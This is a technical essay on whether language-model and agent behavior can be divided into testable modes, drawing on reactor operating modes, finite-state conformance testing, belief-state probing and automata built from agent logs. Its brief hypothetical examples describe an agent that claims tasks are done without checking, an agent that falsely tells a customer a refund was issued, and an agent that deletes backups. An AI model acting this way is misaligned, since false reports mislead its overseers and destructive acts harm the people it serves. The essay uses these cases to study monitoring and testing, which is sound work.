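# Can a language model's behavioral modes be listed and tested like a machine's operating states?

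## How engineers test a machine state by state

Engineers test many machines one operating state at a time. An operating state is a named condition, fixed by the machine's design, with known rules of behavior. An elevator, for example, may be traveling, standing with its doors open, or locked out for repair. A tester who has checked the rules for each state and the moves between states has good reason to trust the machine as a whole. Companies now use language models, which are programs trained to continue text, to carry out long tasks such as writing software, and these models behave in noticeably different ways at different times. Listing those ways of behaving and testing them one by one would be very useful. Whether that is possible depends on what the method requires, which is easiest to see in machines where it already works.

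A pressurized-water reactor has six clearly defined operating modes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists them in its *Standard Technical Specifications*, a model rulebook that plant owners adapt for their own licenses. In the 2021 edition for Westinghouse plants, the mode of a reactor with fuel in it depends on its power level, the average temperature of its cooling water, whether the bolts on the reactor vessel's lid are fully tight, and its multiplication factor. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before, and at exactly 1 the reaction sustains itself.

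| Mode | Name | Multiplication factor | Share of rated power | Coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | 0.99 or more | above 5% | any |
| 2 | Startup | 0.99 or more | 5% or less | any |
| 3 | Hot standby | below 0.99 | – | 350°F or more |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | below 0.99 | – | between 200 and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | below 0.99 | – | 200°F or less |
| 6 | Refueling (at least one lid bolt not fully tight) | – | – | – |

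The two temperature limits vary by plant, but the rest of the table is the same everywhere. A person with the instrument readings can work out the mode from the table. The NRC trains students to do this by giving them a set of plant conditions and asking for the mode.

Each required check applies in particular modes. In Modes 1 and 2, the crew must confirm that the measured reactivity of the core is within 1% of the predicted value. In Modes 3, 4 and 5, and in Mode 2 while the reactor is below the self-sustaining point, the crew checks the shutdown margin, typically every 24 hours. The shutdown margin is the amount by which the reactor would stay shut down even if the most effective control rod were stuck outside the core. With some written exceptions, the crew may not enter a mode until the checks for that mode are up to date. If the plant fails a requirement and the rulebook gives no specific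 remedy, the crew must bring the plant to Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 within 13 and Mode 5 within 37.

Even here, the NRC had to divide some modes because one rule did not fit the whole mode. The shutdown-margin rule covers only part of Mode 2, and the cooling requirements for Mode 5 differ depending on whether the coolant loops are filled.

### Testing a sealed machine

A reactor crew can read the gauges. The general problem is harder because the tester can only feed inputs to a sealed machine and watch its outputs. Edward Moore posed this problem in 1956 in a paper on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments, and most of the later theory concerns finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has finite sets of states, inputs and outputs. Its present state and next input determine both its next state and its output, regardless of how it reached the present state.

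*Conformance Testing*, a survey by Lee and Yannakakis from Bell Laboratories, uses an example machine with three states, s1, s2 and s3, and two inputs, a and b. Input a leaves the machine in its current state and produces the output 0 in s1 and s3, and 1 in s2. Input b moves the machine from s1 to s2 with output 1, from s2 to s3 with output 1, and from s3 back to s1 with output 0.

Suppose a factory has built a device to this specification, and the tester wants to know whether the device follows it. The obvious test, trying every input in every state once, can miss a fault. The sequence ababab is such a test, and a correct device answers 011100. Now suppose that in s3, input b gives the right output but moves the device to s2 instead of back to s1. This faulty device also answers 011100, because the wrong move is the last one in the test and no later output shows where the device ended up.

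The standard solution is the W-method. In 1973, M. P. Vasilevskii proved how long such tests need to be but gave no efficient way to construct them. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a practical construction for machines that the tester can reliably reset to their starting state. The tester needs an input sequence that reaches each state, which here is empty for s1, b for s2 and bb for s3. The tester also needs inputs that tell the states apart. In this machine, ab is enough, since it produces 01 from s1, 11 from s2 and 00 from s3. In each test, the tester resets the machine, brings it to a state, tries one input, and applies ab to find out which state that input led to.

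| What the test checks | Inputs after reset | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| the starting state | ab | 01 |
| s1, input a | aab | 001 |
| s1, input b | bab | 111 |
| s2, input a | baab | 1111 |
| s2, input b | bbab | 1100 |
| s3, input a | bbaab | 11000 |
| s3, input b | bbbab | 11001 |

The faulty device fails the last test, because it answers 11011.

If a device passes all seven tests and has no more than three states, it behaves exactly like the specification on every input sequence. The device gave three different responses to ab, so it has at least three states, and by assumption it has at most three. Each of its states therefore matches exactly one state of the specification. The tests also checked the output and destination of every move, so the two diagrams are the same. Twenty-six inputs are enough to establish how the device behaves on infinitely many sequences, which explains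 why the method is still in use. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues note in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) that current software libraries for inferring a machine's diagram from its responses include the W-method.

Chow tried the method by hand on designs from real projects. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 test sequences, which exposed a sequencing error that tests covering every move, or even every pair of successive moves, could have missed. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 sequences, which exposed eight errors.

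### Why the guarantee needs a limit on the number of states

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the device has no more than three states. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain why some such assumption is unavoidable. If the longest test in a finite set has N inputs, a device could follow the specification for N inputs, deviate from it afterwards, and still pass every test.

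So the tester has to assume an upper bound, m, on the number of states in the device. (Chow used m for an estimate of the number of states in the *correct* design, starting from the design under test. Later authors apply the bound to the machine under test.) If the specification has n states, the device may have up to m − n extra ones. The tests have already located n of the device's states, so any extra state is at most m − n inputs away from one of them. Because the tester does not know which inputs lead there, they must try every sequence of up to m − n inputs, plus one more input to see what the extra state does.

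This gives the size of the test suite. There are n states to start from. With k possible inputs there are k^(m−n+1) strings to try from each, and after each string the tester may need up to n − 1 sequences to identify the state at the end. The product grows roughly as

n² × k^(m−n+1),

which is the order of growth that Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, give for the W-method. They add that no later method improves on it in the worst case.

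For the example, n = 3 and k = 2. If the tester is sure that the device has no extra states, then m = 3 and the formula gives 9 × 2 = 18. The actual suite had seven tests, as the formula describes growth and is not an exact count. If the device might have ten extra states, then m = 13 and the formula gives 9 × 2^11 = 18,432. A computer could still run that many tests quickly, but the number grows much faster with more inputs. Chow also reduced part of a telephone switching system to 11 states and five inputs, for which 135 tests were enough. Allowing for ten extra states would multiply that number by 5^10, or nearly ten million.

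Ten extra states is also not many. Vaandrager and Melse note that every additional flag, or yes-or-no variable, in a program can double the number of states. They find it somewhat surprising that so much research assumes a small m, since a tester with a sealed device usually has no sensible way to justify that assumption. One forgotten flag turns the three-state example into a six-state machine, for which the formula gives 144. With two forgotten flags it gives 9,216, and with three about 38 million.

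Moore illustrated this difficulty with a machine that works like a combination lock and changes its behavior only after one exact sequence of inputs. With two possible inputs at each step and a combination ten inputs long, there are 1,024 sequences to try, and trying a wrong one gives no clue to the right one.

Vaandrager and Melse partly solve this problem by replacing the limit on the number of states with a limit on distance. Every state of the device must lie within a few inputs of a state that the tester already knows how to reach. The number of states this allows grows exponentially with the distance. They prove that test suites from several standard methods, including the W-method, already give the guarantee under this weaker assumption. The tests take no less work to run, but they cover far more possible devices than anyone had shown before, though still not a combination lock with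 a long combination.

### Five conditions

Lee and Yannakakis, and separately Chow, list what the tester has to assume: the machine does not change during the test, every state is reachable, no two states of the specification behave identically, and the number of states has a limit. Restated to also fit systems without a formal specification, these assumptions become five conditions on a system's modes.

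| Condition | Its source in the theory | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Countable: the tester can list the modes, or at least cap their number | the bound m | A lock has a combination of unknown length. |
| Separated: the system is in one mode or another, with a boundary between them | distinct states, with some input that tells any two apart | A dimmer has no point at which dim light becomes bright light. |
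| Identifiable: the tester can find out which mode the system is in | identifying sequences such as ab, or gauges | An alarm panel shows the same green light whether or not the siren is connected. |
| Reachable: the tester can bring the system into each mode | the reset and the sequences that lead to each state | A car's software runs the engine cleanly whenever it detects a test bench. |
| Uniform inside: a test at one point in a mode holds for the rest of it | the same state and input always give the same result | A pump in the "running" state holds pressure when cold and leaks when hot. |

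A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If its modes are not countable, the tester loses the guarantee about the whole system but can still trust the results for the modes already found. If a mode is not uniform, the problem is worse in one respect, because tests of even a well-known mode only sample its behavior. The usual remedy, as in the reactor rules, is to split a mode until one rule fits each part, but this works only if the splitting eventually ends.

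Unpredictability alone does not rule out the method. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic automata, in which one input may lead to any of several next states. Their version still requires a limit on the kinds of faulty machine the tester considers.

### Limiting the conditions of use

A list of internal states is not enough for an automated vehicle, because so much depends on what is happening on the road. Engineers therefore also describe an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the automation is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A domain might consist of divided highways in daylight, without snow, at up to 60 miles per hour. The system must not take over the driving outside its domain, and if conditions fall outside the domain during a trip, it has to hand back control or bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

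A domain limits the machine's inputs but not its internal workings. The tester no longer needs to know how many states the software has, but loses the kind of guarantee the W-method provides. Two trips on the same highway in the same weather can differ in countless ways, so tests within the domain are only samples from it. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems that rely on such evidence. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated them to member countries after July 28, with six months for objections. Engineers can combine the two approaches. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, UN guidance on automated driving covers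 both how to define the domain and the operational states of the automated features.

Researchers disagree about how much confidence such tests can give. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that safety engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands on a critical computer system. Testing alone cannot show that a system is this reliable, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how it works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine-learning systems, whose inner workings are produced by training and remain opaque. They recommend surrounding the learned part with simpler components that check its behavior and that engineers can verify by ordinary means. Others put more trust in training and examining the learned part itself, and Bloomfield and Rushby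 accept that both approaches are necessary in practice.

### Language models and behavioral modes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces the next token: instructions, documents, the conversation so far and its own unfinished reply. From the context, the model computes a probability for every token it could produce. The surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the context and runs the model again. The same context can therefore lead to different replies, and a single test run shows only one of them.

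A language model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed while people use it. Only the context changes during a conversation, so it plays the role of the current state in a finite-state machine. Strictly speaking, a model with a limited context is a finite-state machine, but it has more states than anyone could list, so any useful list of modes has to group enormous numbers of contexts together.

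Unlike Moore's tester, researchers can also look inside a language model. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces an activation for each token. An activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to recognizable properties. To find a direction for formal writing, for example, a researcher can record activations on many formal and many casual texts, average each group, and subtract the casual average from the formal one.

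A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, that researchers train to detect a particular property. It is the closest equivalent to a gauge on a reactor, and a successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property. Steering tests whether changing the activations along a chosen direction changes what the model does. Researchers add that direction to the activations while the model runs. If h is the activation and v the direction, the model continues with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

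Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights. This matters for testing because the W-method assumes that the machine stays the same, and a fine-tuned model is a different machine from the one that passed the earlier tests. A system prompt is text that a developer puts at the start of the context to give the model its role and rules, and it doesn't change the weights.

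An agent is a model in a harness, the software that gives the model tools, permissions and a sequence of steps. For example, the model might write a command to search some files. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hours. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages and tool calls in one run. An agent therefore combines ordinary software, whose states its programmers chose, with a model that nobody designed state by state.

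A behavioral mode is a recurring pattern of behavior in a learned model that holds across many inputs and can give way to another. One rude reply is only an output, and with sampling it may not happen again. If the model stays rude for the rest of the conversation, whatever the subject, and the same pattern appears in other conversations, it makes sense to call it a mode.

A setting that the user chooses differs from a behavioral mode. When someone switches a coding tool to "plan only", the software stores the choice, and a tester can look it up. But the model may behave in several ways under that one setting, and its behavior can change when nobody has touched a setting. For example, an agent that has carefully checked its work for two hours may begin to report tasks as finished without checking them. No designer named that condition or defined where it starts and ends, so the tester has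 to find it before listing it.

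## A model trained on a three-state process

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) gives a short proof that a language model with a limited context is a finite-state machine. The model holds C tokens and always produces its most probable next token. The equivalent machine has one state for every possible string of C tokens. When the model produces a token, the machine moves to the state for the string with the oldest token removed and the new one added at the end. A token supplied by a user or a tool is an input to the machine and causes the same kind of move. The machine is finite because there are finitely many strings of C tokens, and its state always matches the model's context.

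Conversely, a model with a two-token context can imitate any finite-state machine if its vocabulary has a token for each state and each input. The context holds the current state and the latest input, and the model outputs the token for the next state.

If the model samples its tokens, its moves between states become random but the states stay the same, as Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024). They also trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context of up to three. A model this small is easy to test state by state because it has only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts, and they recorded its probabilities in each.

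A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) has 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 states. Even if the tester could rule out extra states, the W-method would require about 10^10005 tests by its formula. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has about 10^9632 possible moves between states, while its training text had 5 × 10^11 tokens.

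Most of these strings are gibberish, so the number of plausible contexts is much smaller. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates it at about T × b^(K−1), where T is the size of the vocabulary, K the length of the context and b the number of tokens that could sensibly come next. If b were only 10, the example would still have 10^1004 plausible contexts.

A finite number of states would help a tester if a result in one state carried over to others, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. A conversation can't return to an earlier state until the context window is full, because each new token makes the context longer. An agent that can write and reread notes outside its context without limit no longer has a finite number of possible states, and Viriyasuthee proves that such a system can carry out any computation.

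### Merging contexts that behave alike

The tester needs a rule for merging contexts into fewer states. The exact rule treats two contexts as one state if each possible continuation has the same probability after both. Suppose a model writes only the letters a and b, and its next letter depends only on whether the text so far contains an even or odd number of a's. All its contexts, however long, then merge into two states. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds the merged states by querying a model, if there are finitely many of them.

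In a real network, exact merging achieves almost nothing, because the network calculates its probabilities from the whole context, and two different contexts hardly ever give exactly the same ones. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore treat two contexts as alike if none of the probabilities they compare differs by more than a tolerance t.

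Two contexts can each be nearly the same as a third without being nearly the same as each other. Suppose a model answers "yes" in three contexts with probability 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, and the tolerance t is 0.10. The first context matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 0.16. The middle context can join either neighbor, so there are two equally good ways to divide the contexts into two states. The number of states depends on the tolerance as well as the model, since a tolerance of 0.20 would give one state and 0.05 would give three.

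Fixed bins avoid the ambiguity. If one bin holds probabilities from 0.5 up to 0.6 and the next holds those from 0.6 up to 0.7, each context belongs to exactly one bin. But this puts 0.59 and 0.61 in different states while 0.50 and 0.59 share one, and someone still has to choose the bin width.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to extract small machines from neural networks, mostly recurrent ones. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, which serves as its state. An early method divided the range of each number into equal intervals and treated every combination of intervals as a state. For a list of 50 numbers, even two intervals per number allow 2^50 states.

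*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) got much better results with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* tests whether the network accepts particular strings, builds the smallest machine that fits the results, and revises that machine whenever it is given a string on which the machine and the network disagree. The researchers looked for such strings by comparing each proposed machine with a second, rough one built from the network's internal numbers. On seven standard toy languages, the method recovered the correct machine in under two seconds each. For networks trained on random languages that need ten states, most of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states and agreed with their networks on more than 99% of strings.

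The method did not produce a testable list of states for networks that had learned something messier. One network classified simple email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction showed that the network also accepted "25.net", which is not an email address. After three minutes, the proposed machine had 134 states, was hardly better than chance on the training strings, and was still growing when time ran out. The method is still useful for detecting faults, including ones that perfect test scores miss.

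Merging tolerances were also a problem in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), which applies three of them to a network trained on strings that repeat "10". The loosest gave a machine that accepted only the empty string. The middle one gave a correct machine of nearly the smallest possible size, and the strictest gave a correct machine with many redundant states.

### Why three hidden states call for endless beliefs

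A network may need many states because it learned its task badly, or because the task requires them even when a very small machine produced the training text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies an example of the second case in which the source is fully known. The source, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states and writes the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each, then writes a letter. State 1 writes A with probability 0.85 and B and C with probability 0.075 each. States 2 and 3 favor B and C, respectively, with the same probabilities.

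A reader sees only the letters. An A usually means state 1, but any state can produce it, so the reader can only keep a probability for each of the three states. These three probabilities are the belief state, which contains everything in the past letters that helps predict future ones.

Suppose the reader starts with no information, at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the first letter is A. The possible move before the letter doesn't change this belief, because the three states are equally likely before and after it. The chances of an A in the three states are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, which happen to add up to 1, so they are also the new belief. The second letter is B, and this update takes more work.

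| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After the process may have moved | 0.7725 | 0.1138 | 0.1138 |
| Multiplied by the chance of writing B | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| Divided by their sum, 0.1632 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

In the second row, for example, 0.7725 = 0.85 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.075 × 0.05. In general, if η is the belief and T(x) is the table of probabilities of moving from each current state to each next state while writing x, the new belief is η T(x) divided by the sum of its entries.

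If the letters had come in the order BA, the belief would be (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), so the two orders lead to different beliefs. Each further letter can triple the number of possible beliefs, and strings of ten letters can lead to as many as 3^10 = 59,049. Although the process has only three states, the number of beliefs an ideal reader could hold has no limit.

The reachable beliefs form a fractal. Each belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Reading an A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle that reaches toward the first corner, and B and C do the same for the other two. Every later letter repeats this, so the set of reachable beliefs consists of three distorted copies of itself, each made of three smaller copies, and so on without end.

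Mess3 is typical in this respect. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) explain that processes with finitely many hidden states generally need infinitely many beliefs for the best prediction. In their simplest example, a process with two hidden states produces beliefs that form a Cantor set, the points left on a line segment after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on.

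Approximate merging can make the list finite again. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) calculates how many states remain. Marzen and Crutchfield cover the triangle with square cells of side ε and count a cell as a state if some belief falls in it. The number of states grows as (1/ε)^d, where d is the fractal's dimension. In one of their examples d is about 1.8, so a tolerance ten times finer needs about 63 times as many states. No value of ε stands out as the right one. Still, beliefs in the same small cell give similar predictions for the whole future, so each merged state is at least approximately uniform.

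### Finding the triangle in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on text from Mess3. The model had four layers, activations of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. It was trained only to predict the next letter and received no information about the hidden states. The researchers then ran the model on every possible input and recorded the final layer's activation at each position. Because they knew the process, they could calculate the correct belief for each input. They used linear regression to look for a formula b ≈ Wa + c that turns an activation a into the belief b, with the same W and c for all inputs.

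The fractal appeared, including its fine detail, on a plane within the 64-dimensional space. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs did about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that each activation was paired with another input's belief, the fitted points collapsed into the middle of the triangle, which shows that the regression could not produce the fractal from just any data.

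A weakness of the Mess3 result is that a network representing only the probabilities of the next letter would pass the same test, because for this process a linear formula converts those probabilities into the belief.

A second process separates the two explanations. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats this forever. It has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions later on. Distances between the represented points closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers, with no single layer containing them all. So the network distinguished contexts that call for the same next output.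 A tester who compared only the next token would have wrongly merged these contexts, much as input a alone cannot distinguish s1 from s3 in the earlier example machine.

This second process also shows that a predictor's states can sometimes be listed. There are thirty-six rather than five, but a tester could visit them all. With Mess3 the tester has no such list, and no boundaries between states either, since a belief like (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) belongs to no corner. The other conditions are better met. The regression measures the belief, and the tester can reach any belief by typing in the letters that lead to it. The tester can still choose a tolerance, divide the triangle into cells and test a few points in each. This is sound only to the extent that the network behaves like the ideal reader between the tested points.

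### From the toy to large models

The 2024 experiments found the beliefs in the activations but did not test whether the network used them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, as the mechanism that builds the geometry. In *Beliefs in Feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on two processes that respond to each other's output. The networks kept a separate belief for each process, which linear probes recovered almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced one of the two beliefs inside the network with a belief from another sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new belief. The replacement did not work this well for every process they tried.

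Separate beliefs could make testing much easier. Ten components with three hidden states each have 3^10 joint states, and a belief over all of them takes 59,048 numbers. If the components affect one another only through the visible tokens, ten separate beliefs hold the same information in 20 numbers, and a tester can examine one component at a time. However, Ehrlich and colleagues found that the separation can break down when the observer records the tokens only in simplified form.

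Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the closest link to real language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. Without further training, they gave each of six openly available models, with up to nine billion parameters, 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden processes, most of them newly invented. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. After that, linear probes could read the beliefs from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. Changing the belief in the last third of the layers shifted the predictions toward those fitting the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. In most models, later layers tended to undo a change made in the early ones.

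So the geometry also appears in larger models trained on other data. But the evidence is weaker than the R² values suggest. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, and they could not rule out that the models represent something else from which a probe can calculate the belief. The models also used the information poorly. On most of the processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a simple method that uses only the last three to five letters.

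Researchers can't run the same test on ordinary text because nobody knows the process that generates it. Without knowing its hidden states, they can't calculate the correct beliefs to fit a probe to. Shai and colleagues expect that the beliefs needed for natural language would have more dimensions than the activations, so a model could hold them only in compressed form. They do not know what the compression would discard. They also suggest that a model has to infer which kind of writer it is reading as well as where that writer is in the text. Bayesian accounts of persona change build on a similar idea.

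A belief about the source of a text is also different from a behavioral mode. Two very different beliefs may lead to the same behavior, and a small change in belief near a threshold may decide whether an agent deletes a file. Mess3 shows that a predictor can need infinitely many internal states even when its source has three, so a long search that finds no short list of states has not necessarily gone wrong. Mess3 does not settle whether a large model's behavior falls into a few broad patterns. Researchers have to look for those patterns in what models do, for instance by building automata from agents' logs.

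## Agent software: state machines drawn from logs and imposed by design

An agent's log looks much more like the record of a finite-state machine than the underlying model's activations do. A coding agent searches some files, edits one, runs the tests and searches again, and the harness records each step under the name of a tool. Most harnesses offer a few dozen tools at most, so treating each tool as a state gives a short list of states. If state-by-state testing works for any part of an agent, it should work for its tool use.

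Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build such machines automatically. They first replace every message in a trace with a short label, which they call an activity. A message that calls a tool usually gets the tool's name, and other messages get a label for the sender and the type of content. The machine ignores the rest of the text. A long trace might become

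user → search → edit → search → execute.

Next they put all the traces into a prefix tree, which has one node for every distinct beginning of a trace. Two of the beginnings in this example, user → search and user → search → edit → search, end in "search". The tree reproduces the log perfectly but is useless as a list of states, because it grows with nearly every new run.

So they merge all the nodes that end in the same activity. The two search nodes become one state. The agent edited after the first search and executed after the second, so this state can lead to either activity. The diagram now has five states (start, user, search, edit and execute) and a loop, because edit leads back to search. To follow new runs, the machine has to allow sequences that nobody recorded. This one allows user → search → execute, for example, or twenty rounds of searching and editing before the agent executes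 anything.

Finally, they remove any transition that occurs only once in the entire log, unless it is the only way out of its state. In a log of thousands of runs, this clears away one-off detours.

Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public logs.

| Log | Task | Runs | Activity types | States | Failure prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Odyssey | phone apps | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | – |
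| Mind2Web | websites | 500 | 7 | 8 | – |
| Who_and_When | work shared among agents | 184 | 8 | 9 | – |
| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 9 | 10 | 0.70 |
| ATBench | safety tests | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 0.89 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 17 | 18 | 0.86 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 19 | 0.78 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 0.80 |
| WebArena | websites | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 0.90 |
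| AgentNet | desktop programs | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 0.89 |
| OSWorld | desktop programs | 2,166 | 26 | 27 | 0.77 |
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 0.94 |

The researchers built each machine from 80% of the runs and replayed the other 20% through it. Replay fitness is the share of a run's steps that the machine can follow, so if it can follow 15 of 20 steps, the fitness is 0.75. Average fitness was at least 0.997 on every log. A machine that allowed any sequence of steps would have a fitness of 1, but when the researchers shuffled the steps of real runs, these machines rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs.

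The last column shows how well a classifier could tell failing runs from successful ones, using measurements taken in each state. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three of the logs have no usable record of success and failure.

### Why the list of states is so short

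In every row of the table, the number of states is one more than the number of activity types. Cho and colleagues prove that this always holds, because the merge leaves one state per activity plus the start state. The telecom machine has 43 states because its log has 42 distinct activity labels, and the count gives no further information about how the agents behave.

The number of states depends on the choice of labels. The agents in the SWE-agent log used 175 different commands, which the researchers grouped into seven categories before building the machine. If they had given each command its own label, the machine would have had more than 175 states. The airline machine has 18 states when each tool has its own label, and six when the labels record only who sent a message and whether it involved a tool. Cho and colleagues also found the same number of states each time they split a log at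 random. This is weak evidence that the states are real modes, because any split that contains every label gives the same count.

Other methods for learning machines from examples, applied to the same telecom log, gave 1, 75, 211 and 63,897 states, the last from a run that reached its time limit. Some of these methods normally need negative examples, meaning sequences that the agent could never produce, but a log contains only what happened. Cho and colleagues note that E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough to identify the right machine in general. They therefore say that their machine describes which activities followed which in the log, and does not recover the process that generated them.

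### What one state can hide

Suppose a customer-service agent emails a customer that a refund has gone through. In one run it has, and in another the agent never issued it. Both steps get the label "send email", so both runs enter the same state, and the state machine flags neither run. An engineer could split the state into true and false emails, much as the reactor rules split a mode. But then someone has to check each email against the refund records, which is most of the work the list of states was supposed to save.

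Replay fitness, which measures how closely a run follows the machine, predicts failure no better than chance on its own, because failing runs follow the machine as closely as successful ones. Cho and colleagues built one machine from the successful tau2-bench runs and another from the failures, and the two were identical. The machines differed on the SWE-agent logs, where successful runs used only 9 of the 25 states. But the other 16 states were rare variants of tool output, so they shouldn't be counted as 16 more ways of working.

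The classifier does better because it measures what happens inside the states: how often a run visits each one, how long the messages are, how many errors occur and how unusual each transition is. Failing SWE-agent runs went back to earlier steps 55 times on average, against 25 for successful runs, and the state-based measurements predicted failure better than run length did (0.79 against 0.66). A monitor using two simple rules raised the alarm about a third of the way through a run, but it was right only slightly more often than an alarm on every run would have been. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed, compared with 84.3% of all runs in that log.

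Missing steps, such as a required check that an agent skipped, are also hard to catch. When the researchers deleted one step from telecom runs, the machine rejected only 61% of them.

The tau2-bench logs contain runs by four models from 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. For each of the three sets of tasks, a single state machine replays all four models' runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the harness shapes the structure of the runs more than the model does. The score is perfect partly because the machine was built from all four models' runs. A machine built from one model's runs replays the other models' runs with an average fitness between 0.962 and 0.990. Their conclusion is still plausible, because agents with the same tools and company rules can do things in only a limited number of sensible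 orders.

A state machine that fits all four models equally well can't be used to distinguish them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test the model itself. The diagram could be the same even if one model lied to customers and the others didn't. The models do differ in how often they take each path and in how they fail. A classifier trained on one model's failures had an average AUROC of 0.88 on that model and 0.79 on the others.

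### How many runs are enough

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many runs a log needs before the machine is likely to be complete. If a transition occurs in a run with probability p, the chance that it is missing from N independent runs is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np). With r transitions, each at least this common, the chance of missing any of them is at most r × e^(−Np). To keep this below δ, the log needs

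N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ).

The SWE-agent calculation uses r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so r/δ is 1,020, its natural logarithm is 6.93, and N is 693 runs. The arithmetic is right, but the proof leaves out the method's final step, which usually deletes transitions seen only once. To be kept, a transition that never occurs twice in the same run has to appear in at least two runs, which raises the requirement to about 920 runs. The SWE-agent log has 2,000, so it is still large enough.

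The more serious limitation is p, because the guarantee covers only transitions that occur in at least 1% of runs. For a transition with probability one in a million, the same formula gives 6.93 million runs. A log of 2,000 runs would have a 0.2% chance of containing that transition, and if it did, the method would probably delete it as a detour. Deleting detours is reasonable when the aim is a tidy diagram, but it could also remove an agent's only attempt to delete a company's backups.

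The tester also cannot get p from the log, because the log has no frequency for a transition that never occurred. The tester therefore has to assume a value, much as the W-method needs an assumed limit on the number of states.

### Sorting steps by what they say

A tester can get finer states by using more of the text. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from Rival Research for sorting and searching very large agent logs. In the main example, four models reviewed 2,737 warnings from code security scanners to decide which flaws were real. All four used the same harness and together produced 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps.

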